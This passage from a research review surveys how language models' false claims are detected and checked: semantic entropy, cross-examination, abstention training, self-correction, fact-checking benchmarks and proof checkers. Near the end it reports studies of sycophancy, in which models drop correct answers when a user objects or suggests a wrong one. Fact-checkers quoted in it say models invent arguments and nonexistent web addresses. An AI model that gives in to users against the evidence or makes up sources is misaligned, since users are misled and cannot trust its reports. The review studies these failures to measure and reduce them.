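3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose six of ten answers share one meaning, three share a second and one has a third. The three terms are 0.6 × 0.51, 0.3 × 1.20 and 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23. They add up to an entropy of 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, even if their wording varied.

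Entropy computed from the probabilities of exact wordings lacks this last property, which is why it performs worse. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a simple probe. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) improved with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for current models.

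The method can wrongly separate answers that agree. When Llama 2 gave a launch date as 1998 in some answers and 1 October 1998 in others, the method put them in different groups and reported uncertainty. It also gives only one score per question. In the example with groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90 whether the user saw the majority answer or the answer that appeared once.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim could answer, then computed the entropy of new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

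In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, Karin Verspoor objected that "using an LLM to evaluate an LLM-based method does seem circular". One model writes the answers, a second compares them and a third grades the results. The circularity is mild in the comparison, because judging that two answers mean the same thing doesn't require knowing whether they are true. It would be more serious in the grading, but Farquhar and colleagues checked the automatic grades against human ones.

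### Falsehoods that a model repeats

The formula also shows the main weakness of every method based on agreement. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 even if all ten are wrong. A model that consistently repeats a popular misconception, or still gives Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, therefore appears as reliable as one that answers correctly.

If a model gets 100 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time on 30 of them, any cutoff that accepts unanimous answers misses those 30 and detects at most 70% of the errors. Drawing more samples would not help, since it only gives a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer. Farquhar and colleagues counted all wrong answers, not just arbitrary ones, so the AUROC of 0.790 already accounts for consistent errors. They conclude that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the total in the models they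 tested. If developers reduce arbitrary errors, for example by training models to abstain when unsure, a larger share of the remaining errors will be consistent, and agreement will become a weaker signal that an answer is correct.

### Questioning the answer

A model may repeat a false claim each time it is asked, but say other things that conflict with it. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-examination to look for such conflicts. One model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both parts with different prompts.

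In their example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee replies that the god is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, so the examiner rejects the claim. Cohen and colleagues report that, across several sets of factual questions, the method caught over 70% of incorrect claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were incorrect.

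Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to invented references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked six models for five titles of existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each title. They counted a title as hallucinated if the search found no match, as happened with 47% of GPT-4's titles and 77% of those from one Llama 2 model. They then tested each model on its own titles, directly by asking whether the work exists, and indirectly by asking who wrote it in three separate sessions and comparing the lists of authors. If the work is real, the model should name the same authors each time, but if it made up the title, it has to make up the authors as well.

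The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For GPT-4 the two kinds were about equally good, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the indirect question and 0.89 for the best direct one. Combining both kinds gave the best results for every model. But the indirect check failed when GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors in all three sessions, because the false title resembled *Introduction to Operations Research*, which they did write.

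*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers them, and uses the answers to write a final version. In the paper's example, ChatGPT includes Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

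A model tends to repeat the errors in its draft if the draft is in its input when it answers the test questions. When Llama 65B was asked questions such as which politicians were born in Boston, 17% of the names it listed were correct. This rose to 29% when the model answered the test questions with the draft in its input, and to 36% when it answered them without the draft. Without the draft, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On a harder set of lists, the model removed more than half of the wrong items and kept nearly all the correct ones.

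Dhuliawala and colleagues used no outside sources. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model checking its own answers without them may confirm a wrong one, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

### What a model must know to find an error

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, test how much a model can detect when asked a single question. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase 26,803 true sentences and then make each one false by changing a single term, such as changing a musician from Scotland into one from Ireland. In a new session, they asked the model whether each sentence contained misinformation.

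GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when the prompt told it to think step by step. Judging by its accuracy figures, the share of true sentences it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 4% to 11%. GPT-4 Turbo did about the same, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters caught 68.5%.

Kadotani and colleagues conclude that a model can detect its hallucinations if its parameters contain enough knowledge of the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. Detection was also better for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views, a rough measure of how much text about them a model was trained on.

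The model wrote these false sentences because the researchers asked for falsehoods, although the headline figure describes them as the model's "own" hallucinations. As a check, Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the changed term and had the model fill the gap. It chose the same false term in 3.2% of cases, more than the 0.8% they would expect by chance, but the low rate means the model probably would not have written most of the false sentences on its own. Natural errors are probably harder to detect, judging by Kadavath and colleagues' results.

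### Learning when to abstain

A system can withhold answers that it estimates are likely to be wrong. Developers can train the model to say "I don't know", or leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with its extended reasoning switched off. They set a confidence threshold of 65% or 85% and designed the scoring so that answering had a better expected score than withholding only when the chance of being right was above that threshold.

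They collected four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and trained a copy of the model, the selector, to predict which answers were correct. They calibrated the selector and the original model's P(True) on the same separate set of questions, then compared the two. The second test, NQ-Open, consists of questions that people had typed into Google, and neither method was trained or calibrated on it. The table shows results averaged over the two thresholds.

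| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among these | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the calibrated P(True) had allowed only two answers out of 2,000. Giving P(True) the selector's training labels did not improve it as much, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers that the original score did not contain.

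On NQ-Open, the selector again made fewer errors, but it would have scored better by never answering. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it was too confident on unfamiliar questions, so its threshold let too many wrong answers through. Part of the apparent failure came from the automatic grader, which accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. After a partial human review corrected some of the grader's labels, the selector's score rose but stayed below zero.

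Training the model itself gave no clear result. Terven and colleagues ran reinforcement learning in four variants, each from three random seeds, and the differences between the variants changed direction from seed to seed. One possible difficulty, they suggest, is that the training compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question. If all of them attempt an answer, a stricter threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison does not change and training does not push the model towards abstaining. Terven and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning cannot teach abstention, and other groups have reported gains with different rewards and graders.

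### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

A system can also try to fix the error. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether their first answers were right. Accuracy usually fell, because the models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some earlier successes had relied on the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which no real user could do. A survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), similarly found little evidence that prompting alone makes self-correction work on ordinary tasks, but it found better results where models had reliable outside feedback or a lot of additional training.

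Both conclusions mainly concern models that were not specially trained to correct themselves. Reinforcement learning can teach them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at competition mathematics problems. Before the training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, as Huang and colleagues would have expected. After the training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

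In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of its model R1-Zero on a demanding high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and began going back over earlier steps, without having been shown examples of this. Such reasoning is now standard in leading models. The model's first ideas may also have improved, so the increase in accuracy does not measure self-correction alone.

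These results are more consistent with the earlier ones than they first appear. A reasoning model gets no feedback while it works on a new problem, but during training it got a great deal from a program that checked its answers. It has therefore practiced finding the kinds of errors that the program could detect. The mathematics results don't show whether this practice carries over to facts that no program can check. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration is a reason for caution, since a model may reason its way to firm confidence in a wrong answer.

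Self-correction should be easiest where checking an answer takes less work than finding one, as in the subset-sum problem. Kadavath and colleagues saw some evidence that their models had an advantage in checking. As the models grew, they improved faster at picking out their own correct answers than at producing correct answers.

The advantage is smaller for facts held in memory, because checking someone's birthday from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it. Checking can still help when the model has the relevant knowledge but did not use it the first time, as with Clinton's birthplace. It can also rule out an answer that conflicts with other facts the model has learned, such as a date that would make a politician eight years old when first elected. But if the title of Kalai's dissertation was never in the training data, further questions can at most show that the model has no settled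 answer, and the correct title has to come from another source.

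## Checking a claim against outside evidence

A checker that never learned the title of Kalai's dissertation has to get it from a source. Most systems that check claims against documents go through the same six steps. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had language models write news stories with errors in them, including one about the tennis player Aryna Sabalenka winning the 2024 Australian Open that gave the wrong date for the final. A sentence in such a story might read "She beat Zheng Qinwen in the final at Rod Laver Arena on 20 January." A checker would handle it like this:

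1. Split the sentence into atomic claims. Here there are three: she beat Zheng in the final, the final was at Rod Laver Arena, and it took place on 20 January.
2. Make each claim self-contained. The third becomes "The 2024 Australian Open women's final took place on 20 January 2024."
3. Search for documents, using the claim itself or questions such as "When was the 2024 Australian Open women's final?"
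4. Select the passages that bear on the claim, such as the line of a match report that gives the date.
5. Decide whether the passages support the claim, refute it or leave it open. The final was on 27 January, so an accurate report refutes the third claim and should support the other two.
6. Combine the verdicts. The sentence scores 67% if the score is the share of claims that hold, but it counts as false if one false claim is enough.

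### Where the steps go wrong

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed for only 74% of sentences.

Splitting a sentence into claims is harder than it looks because a short phrase can contain several. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small checking models, gives the example of a sentence saying that some airlines regard both weather and labour problems as outside their control, "but experts disagree". The sentence makes four claims, because it says that some airlines hold this view about each problem and that experts disagree about each. In the source, a broadcast transcript, the expert accepts the airlines' excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. A checker that treats "experts disagree" as a single claim can easily miss the error.

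A claim taken out of context may also become ambiguous. In *FEVER*, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) give the example "David Beckham was with United." Most readers would think of Manchester United, but Wikipedia has articles on many things called United, including an airline.

A search can fail because the claim does not contain the words needed to find the evidence. "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is easy to refute with a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim does not mention Hawaii. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) looked by hand at 20 claims from *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Google searches based on the claim and on questions written by a model found useful evidence for nine of them, while searches based on questions written by people would have found it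 for 16.

Irrelevant passages can mislead a model. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, gave ChatGPT true and false claims from a game in which players try to fool each other. It judged 88.5% of the claims correctly when given only the right passage, and 83.5% when given the right passage and about nine random ones. With only random passages, its accuracy was 55.9%, lower than the 66.7% it reached with no passages.

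Even with the right passage, the verdict may depend on how much the reader assumes beyond the text. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not give enough information to refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. A checker that applies ordinary common sense would label the claim refuted.

Simple rules for combining verdicts on separate pieces of evidence can fail. The first system that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos built called the evidence "conflicting" whenever it classified one piece as supporting the claim and another as refuting it. Only 10% of these "conflicting" verdicts were right, even when people had supplied the evidence, because the system often mistook background information for a refutation.

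### Checking against Wikipedia

FEVER set the standard format for research on this task. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, wrote claims based on them and altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping a name. They labelled each of the 185,445 claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" and marked the sentences that justified the first two labels. About one claim in six needed evidence from more than one sentence.

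Thorne and colleagues' system chose the right label for 50.9% of the test claims, compared with 33% for guessing. Its score fell to 31.9% when it also had to provide the right evidence, so more than a third of its correct labels lacked that evidence. Five years later, in tests by Guan and colleagues, models with retrieval classified about 93% of a sample of FEVER claims correctly, but they chose between only two labels and did not have to identify the evidence.

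People wrote FEVER's claims one at a time, whereas a chatbot's answer can contain dozens. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a score for such answers:

FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts in the answer

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) measures the percentage of facts in a model's answer that a reference source supports, averaged over the answers the model gives and excluding abstentions. Models wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into facts and checked them against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

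To save money, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a retrieval system finds Wikipedia passages and a model labels each fact. For each of the three models tested, the best variant came within two percentage points of the score from human annotators. But an average can be accurate even when many of the labels are wrong, because facts wrongly accepted offset facts wrongly rejected. Labelling InstructGPT's facts at random would give a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human figure, while a small Llama model that read the retrieved passages was off by 14.1 points. ChatGPT was better than Llama at judging single facts, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts, so they didn't cancel out. The best combination of methods using Llama therefore gave more accurate averages when the models being scored were InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The automatic score is more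 useful for comparing models than for identifying which sentences to doubt.

FActScore also depends on Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found that three were mislabeled, typically because the information was on a different Wikipedia page. In another case, Wikipedia contradicted itself.

### Search snippets and full documents

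Wikipedia does not cover everything people ask about, so researchers next searched the whole web. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). In SAFE, a model splits an answer into self-contained facts. For each fact, it writes up to five Google queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the fact. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE gave the same label as human annotators 72% of the time. Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the disagreements and agreed with SAFE in 76.

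The search service gives SAFE only a short extract from each page, with the page's title and link. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), this works well for facts that an encyclopedia would state in a sentence. But evidence in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long paper may not appear in an extract, and SAFE can then mark a true claim as unsupported. It can also accept a false claim because an extract contains similar wording.

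Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". A search would confirm that the cited paper exists and has the right title and authors, but a checker would have to read it to learn that SimpleQA's answers should not change over time. They also compared SAFE with two human annotators on more than 120 claims about research papers. SAFE agreed with the annotators in 94.0% of cases on whether the cited work existed, but in only 81.8% on whether it supported the claim. Their own judge, which opens the documents, agreed with the annotators on support in 87.9% of cases. The sample was small, and the difference between SAFE and their judge amounts to only about seven claims.

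Reading full documents with a large model takes a lot of computation, since one short biography can require more than a hundred comparisons between facts and passages. *MiniCheck* reduces this by using a model of 770 million parameters that only classifies whether a document supports a sentence. To create training examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote a passage that included them. Removing one of the sentences produced a very similar passage that no longer supported the claim. Because both passages are about the same subject, a model trained on such pairs can't rely on matching topics alone.

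The test set combines ten earlier datasets, with about 13,000 claims in all. Because most of the claims in some datasets are supported, *MiniCheck* reports balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

In this test, an unsupported claim counts as false. A checker that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones scores 85%, and one that gives every claim the same verdict scores 50%. The small model scored 74.7% and cost $0.24 to run on the test, while GPT-4 scored 75.3% and cost $107. Both scores are only about halfway between 50% and a perfect score. On answers to questions written by experts, no system scored above 60%.

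*MiniCheck* also questions the first step of the pipeline, splitting each sentence before checking it. Splitting doubled GPT-4's cost and raised its score only from 75.3% to 75.6%, and the small model did slightly worse with it. Splitting may still help in finding evidence, and it shows a reader which part of a sentence is wrong.

### A poor writer can be a good checker

Checking a claim against documents and writing from memory require different abilities. Guan and colleagues had four models complete sentences and write short paragraphs about subjects with Wikipedia pages, and paid annotators to check the results. FLAN-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, was the least accurate of the four at these writing tasks. Only 33.3% of its completed sentences and 10.2% of the sentences in its paragraphs were factual, compared with 89.8% and 37.4% for GPT-3.5.

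They then used FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT as checkers, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy on the claims from the game.

| Checker | Without passages | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | 77.5% |
| ChatGPT | 66.7% | 79.1% |

FLAN-T5 had less factual knowledge than ChatGPT but made better use of the passages. The difference was larger for model-written paragraphs. When FLAN-T5 labeled a sentence factual, the label was correct 76% of the time, compared with 52% for ChatGPT. Guan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages affect FLAN-T5 less because its training included many noisy inputs, but they did not test this explanation. These models are old, and FLAN-T5's advantage may not extend to current ones. Still, the result shows that the errors a model makes when writing are a poor guide to how well it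 can check claims against documents.

Models that rely on documents can also be misled by false ones. Guan and colleagues replaced the evidence for FEVER claims with a single sentence written to support the wrong verdict. FLAN-T5's accuracy fell to 9.4% and ChatGPT's to 24.0%, both far below their accuracy with no evidence. The models mostly judged correctly whether the sentence supported the claim, so they had verified groundedness, but against a false source. ChatGPT did better because it relied more on what it had learned in training, a tendency that can also make a model ignore a correct document that contradicts its memory.

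### Claims that journalists have checked

AVeriTeC brings these tests closer to the work of fact-checkers. It contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own, then broke the investigation into questions and answers with sources. They were supposed to use only documents that existed before the claim, since later ones might report the fact-checkers' verdict. The possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which includes true statements that mislead by leaving something out.

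People often disagree about such verdicts. When a second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, they gave the same verdict as the first group on about 71 of them. Corrected for chance agreement among the four possible verdicts, that is 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A checker that matches the official verdict 75% of the time may therefore be closer to human performance than it appears.

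*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with 21 entries. A system received credit only if its verdict was right and its evidence was close enough to the annotators' evidence. The winner, which used GPT-4o, scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' own system. The winner scored 73% on refuted claims and 64% on supported ones, but only 19% on claims with conflicting evidence and 12% on claims with too little evidence. About two thirds of the claims were false, so several teams never used the two rarer verdicts. A checker that cannot recognise missing evidence is risky for users because it will give a firm verdict anyway.

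Some of the errors had little to do with the models' judgement. One team found that, for 297 of 500 claims, the software that prepared the documents had failed to extract at least one document containing the evidence. Other mistakes made the task easier, such as including the journalists' own fact-checks in the document collection for some claims. The organisers later removed these fact-checks.

The score for evidence was also flawed because it mainly measured shared wording. Evidence with the wrong numbers could score well if its phrasing was close to the annotators'. The score had almost no correlation with human ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had covered. Even human annotators would often have failed, since when two of them worked on the same claim, their questions and answers matched at 0.22 on average, below the pass mark of 0.25.

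*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the organisers of the 2025 competition instead asked a language model to compare the evidence fact by fact. They also wanted systems that others could reproduce and run cheaply. The results in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) show that the rankings depended heavily on the scoring method. The organisers' own system had the highest score under the old method, 50%, but tied for the lowest under the new one, 20%. The winner scored 41% and 33%, respectively. These figures cannot show whether systems improved between the two years, because the rules, claims and scoring had all changed.

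### News stories written by models

The claims that fact-checkers examine have usually attracted enough attention for someone to write about them, but invented news often has no such record. Yao, Sun and Xue manually extracted 1,337 atomic claims from 92 stories written by GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4, and asked the models to check them. People then searched the web to determine the correct verdicts.

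The models did much better with claims from national and international news than with claims from local news. On its own stories, GPT-4o failed to give a correct, properly reasoned verdict for 39% of claims from national stories and 80% of claims from local ones. In most of these failures, it gave no verdict. The models also did better with lasting facts, such as Sabalenka's nationality, than with events, such as where a particular match took place. Yao and colleagues attribute both differences to training data, which contain more about famous events and stable facts.

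The researchers then gave GPT-4o Google results for 697 claims from its own stories. In the table, a verdict counts as right only if the model gave no faulty reason for it.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| True claims: right verdict | 87% | 67% |
| True claims: wrong verdict | 2% | 15% |
| True claims: no verdict | 11% | 18% |
| False claims: right verdict | 38% | 70% |
| False claims: wrong verdict | 5% | 13% |
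| False claims: no verdict | 56% | 16% |

Overall, search raised the share of claims the model judged correctly from 49% to 69%, and the share it judged wrongly from 4.7% to 13%. It helped the model catch false claims but made it worse at confirming true ones. When the model did give a verdict, it was wrong 16% of the time with search, compared with 9% without. Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, 55 followed irrelevant results, 27 came from faulty reasoning, and 10 came after the search found nothing.

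GPT-4o often gave a verdict even when the search returned nothing, and it was usually right. Yao and colleagues suspect that it treated the empty results as a sign that the claim was false. This worked well in their test, where 76% of the claims were false, but it would work badly on an ordinary newspaper, where most claims are true.

A search that finds nothing can still be evidence against a claim. One of the invented stories reports a volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts. Thousands of pages would mention a real eruption within hours, so finding none is a strong reason to reject the story. Another story says Watertown is hosting a free rave in a park. A real rave might leave nothing a search engine could find, so an empty result is only weak evidence against the story. A checker therefore has to estimate how likely it is that someone would have recorded the event if it were real,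 and few of these tests measure that ability.

### Search agents and human fact-checkers

A newer kind of checker is an agent, a model that decides what to search for and when to stop. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (October 2026) collects earlier results in which agents that find their own evidence reach 54.2% to 72.8% accuracy, while those given evidence collected by people exceed 81.6%. Much of the error therefore comes from finding the evidence, as it did in the first AVeriTeC experiments. The paper proposes turning the published guidelines of fact-checking organisations into written instructions for agents.

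*ClaimCheck* (2025) lists eleven results on 500 AVeriTeC claims, with accuracy ranging from 41.5% to 75.2% when only the verdict is scored. Since 61% of those claims are false, a program that always answered "refuted" would beat four of the eleven. Many of the systems use GPT-4o or smaller models, and the best agents of late 2026 may do considerably better.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims rated by the American organisation PolitiFact. The models worked from memory, with their built-in web search, or with context selected by the researchers. The researchers found the models reliable only with the selected context, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor web search was an adequate substitute. Some of the models' disagreement with PolitiFact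 may be about degree, because its labels include grades such as "half true".

Tests like these cannot show that a model is better than professional fact-checkers, because the fact-checkers' verdicts serve as the correct answers. *CANDY* (2025) instead compares GPT-4o with laypeople on 140 Chinese claims. For claims from after the model's training data ended, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. People with a search engine were right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on their level of education. With both GPT-4o and web retrieval, they reached 77% to 87%, the best result for every group. For older claims, GPT-4o alone scored 78% and beat two of the four education groups that had only a search engine. *CANDY* concludes that help from the model consistently beats help from web search, but web search was slightly better in two of the eight comparisons.

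Professional fact-checkers also have to explain their verdicts. Those interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) had little confidence in models for this task. One said that models make up arguments to support their verdicts, even when the evidence clearly points the other way. Another had seen them cite web addresses that do not exist. Readers cannot check a verdict against an invented source, so the verdict is hard to use even if it is right.

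### When a program decides

For some claims, a program can take over the fifth step and decide the verdict, which then no longer depends on a model's reading of a passage. A calculator can check whether 48,317 + 6,254 is 54,571. A unit test can check whether a piece of code gives the right output for one chosen input. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules.

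These programs differ in how much a positive result establishes. For example, a function meant to identify leap years might return "yes" for every year divisible by 4. It would pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but be wrong about 2100. The tests miss this error because they cover only the inputs someone chose, while a proof can cover all inputs.

Lean is a programming language and a widely used proof checker. The user writes a theorem as an expression with an exact meaning and the proof as another expression. A small program called the kernel then checks whether the second proves the first. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still produce a reliable result, because the kernel rejects the 99 bad proofs. A theorem may still be true if a proof of it is rejected, and refuting it requires a proof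 of its negation. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is short enough for experts to examine, and other programs can recheck the proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work a computer-checked proof can save a reader. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is more than 100 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics, so few people can check all of it. With a computer-checked proof, a doubtful mathematician only has to run the checker, look at the list of axioms the proof uses, and read the formal statement of the theorem, which needs only whole numbers, addition and powers.

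The same method has wider use in software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. This kind of work used to take experts years. For example, the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

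### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not whether the statement expresses what people had in mind.

The risk is small for Fermat's theorem, because the statement is short and many people know it. If someone forgot the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no valid proof could exist. Other slips make a statement easier to prove. If the conditions accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet them, and the theorem would be trivially true.

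Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can make an account balance negative, and a programmer writes this as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0" with natural numbers. Lean will immediately accept a proof of this for any withdrawal. The formal statement is true, but the bank's real accounts could still be overdrawn.

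Proofs about software call for the same care. Suppose someone proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a far stronger guarantee than any number of tests could give, but it does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or whether the library computes the right results. A user told only that the library is "verified" may assume the proof covers all three.

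With everyday claims too, what a program checks can differ from what the speaker meant. One AVeriTeC claim is a politician's statement that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. The evidence gives total emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and a calculator confirms a drop of 12%. But carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, and the annotators' verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The verdict depended on which years the politician should have mentioned.

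Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original intention. A language model can help by translating the statement back into plain English, but the result again depends on how well the model reads. A stricter method is to add a bug that the proof should rule out, then try to prove the same statement again. If the bank's programmer removed the check that blocks withdrawals larger than the balance, the proof would still succeed, which shows that the statement never expressed the bank's requirement.

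## Systematic errors when models judge claims

Unlike a proof checker's verdict, a language model's can change with factors irrelevant to whether a claim is true, such as the user's opinion, who supposedly wrote a text, or how often a false sentence appears in the search results. These errors are biased in one direction, so repeating the check does not average them out.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often test for it by expressing doubt after a model answers a question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The drop was smaller than the share of reversals because some reversals corrected wrong answers. The question contains no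 evidence about the claim, so it gives the model no reason to change its verdict.

Models give in more often when the user names a particular wrong answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found this for every model it tested, using challenges that were otherwise nearly identical. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, has one prompt that puts a wrong answer into the original question and another that challenges the model after it has answered. Only the first names the wrong answer, so a difference in results between the two could come from the naming or the timing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) therefore adds a version of the later challenge that also names the wrong answer.

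Models seem to follow a suggested answer more often when it comes after their own answer than when it comes with the question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested open models with the sentence "I think the answer is X". Post-trained models followed it on 12–52% of the questions they knew when it came with the question, and on 61–100% of all questions when it came after their own answer. The different sets of questions may explain part of the gap. The post-trained versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up answers they were sure of about as readily as uncertain ones, which looks like compliance rather than a response to evidence. Qwen2.5, by contrast, gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

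*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures how often a user's wrong opinion makes a model abandon a correct answer. To exclude lucky guesses, it includes only questions that the model answers correctly in both orders of the options. A question counts against the model if at least one wrong opinion changes its answer, so the rate is higher than the chance that any single opinion changes it. The rate rose when the user repeated the opinion over several rounds.

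Training can increase or reduce sycophancy. According to the history in *Not One Belief* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found that it grew with model size and with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to human raters who reward agreement, and Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced it by fine-tuning models on simple synthetic data. A remedy could appear to work just because it makes a model answer "uncertain" whenever a user disagrees. To detect this, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts shifts from correct to uncertain separately from shifts to the user's wrong answer.

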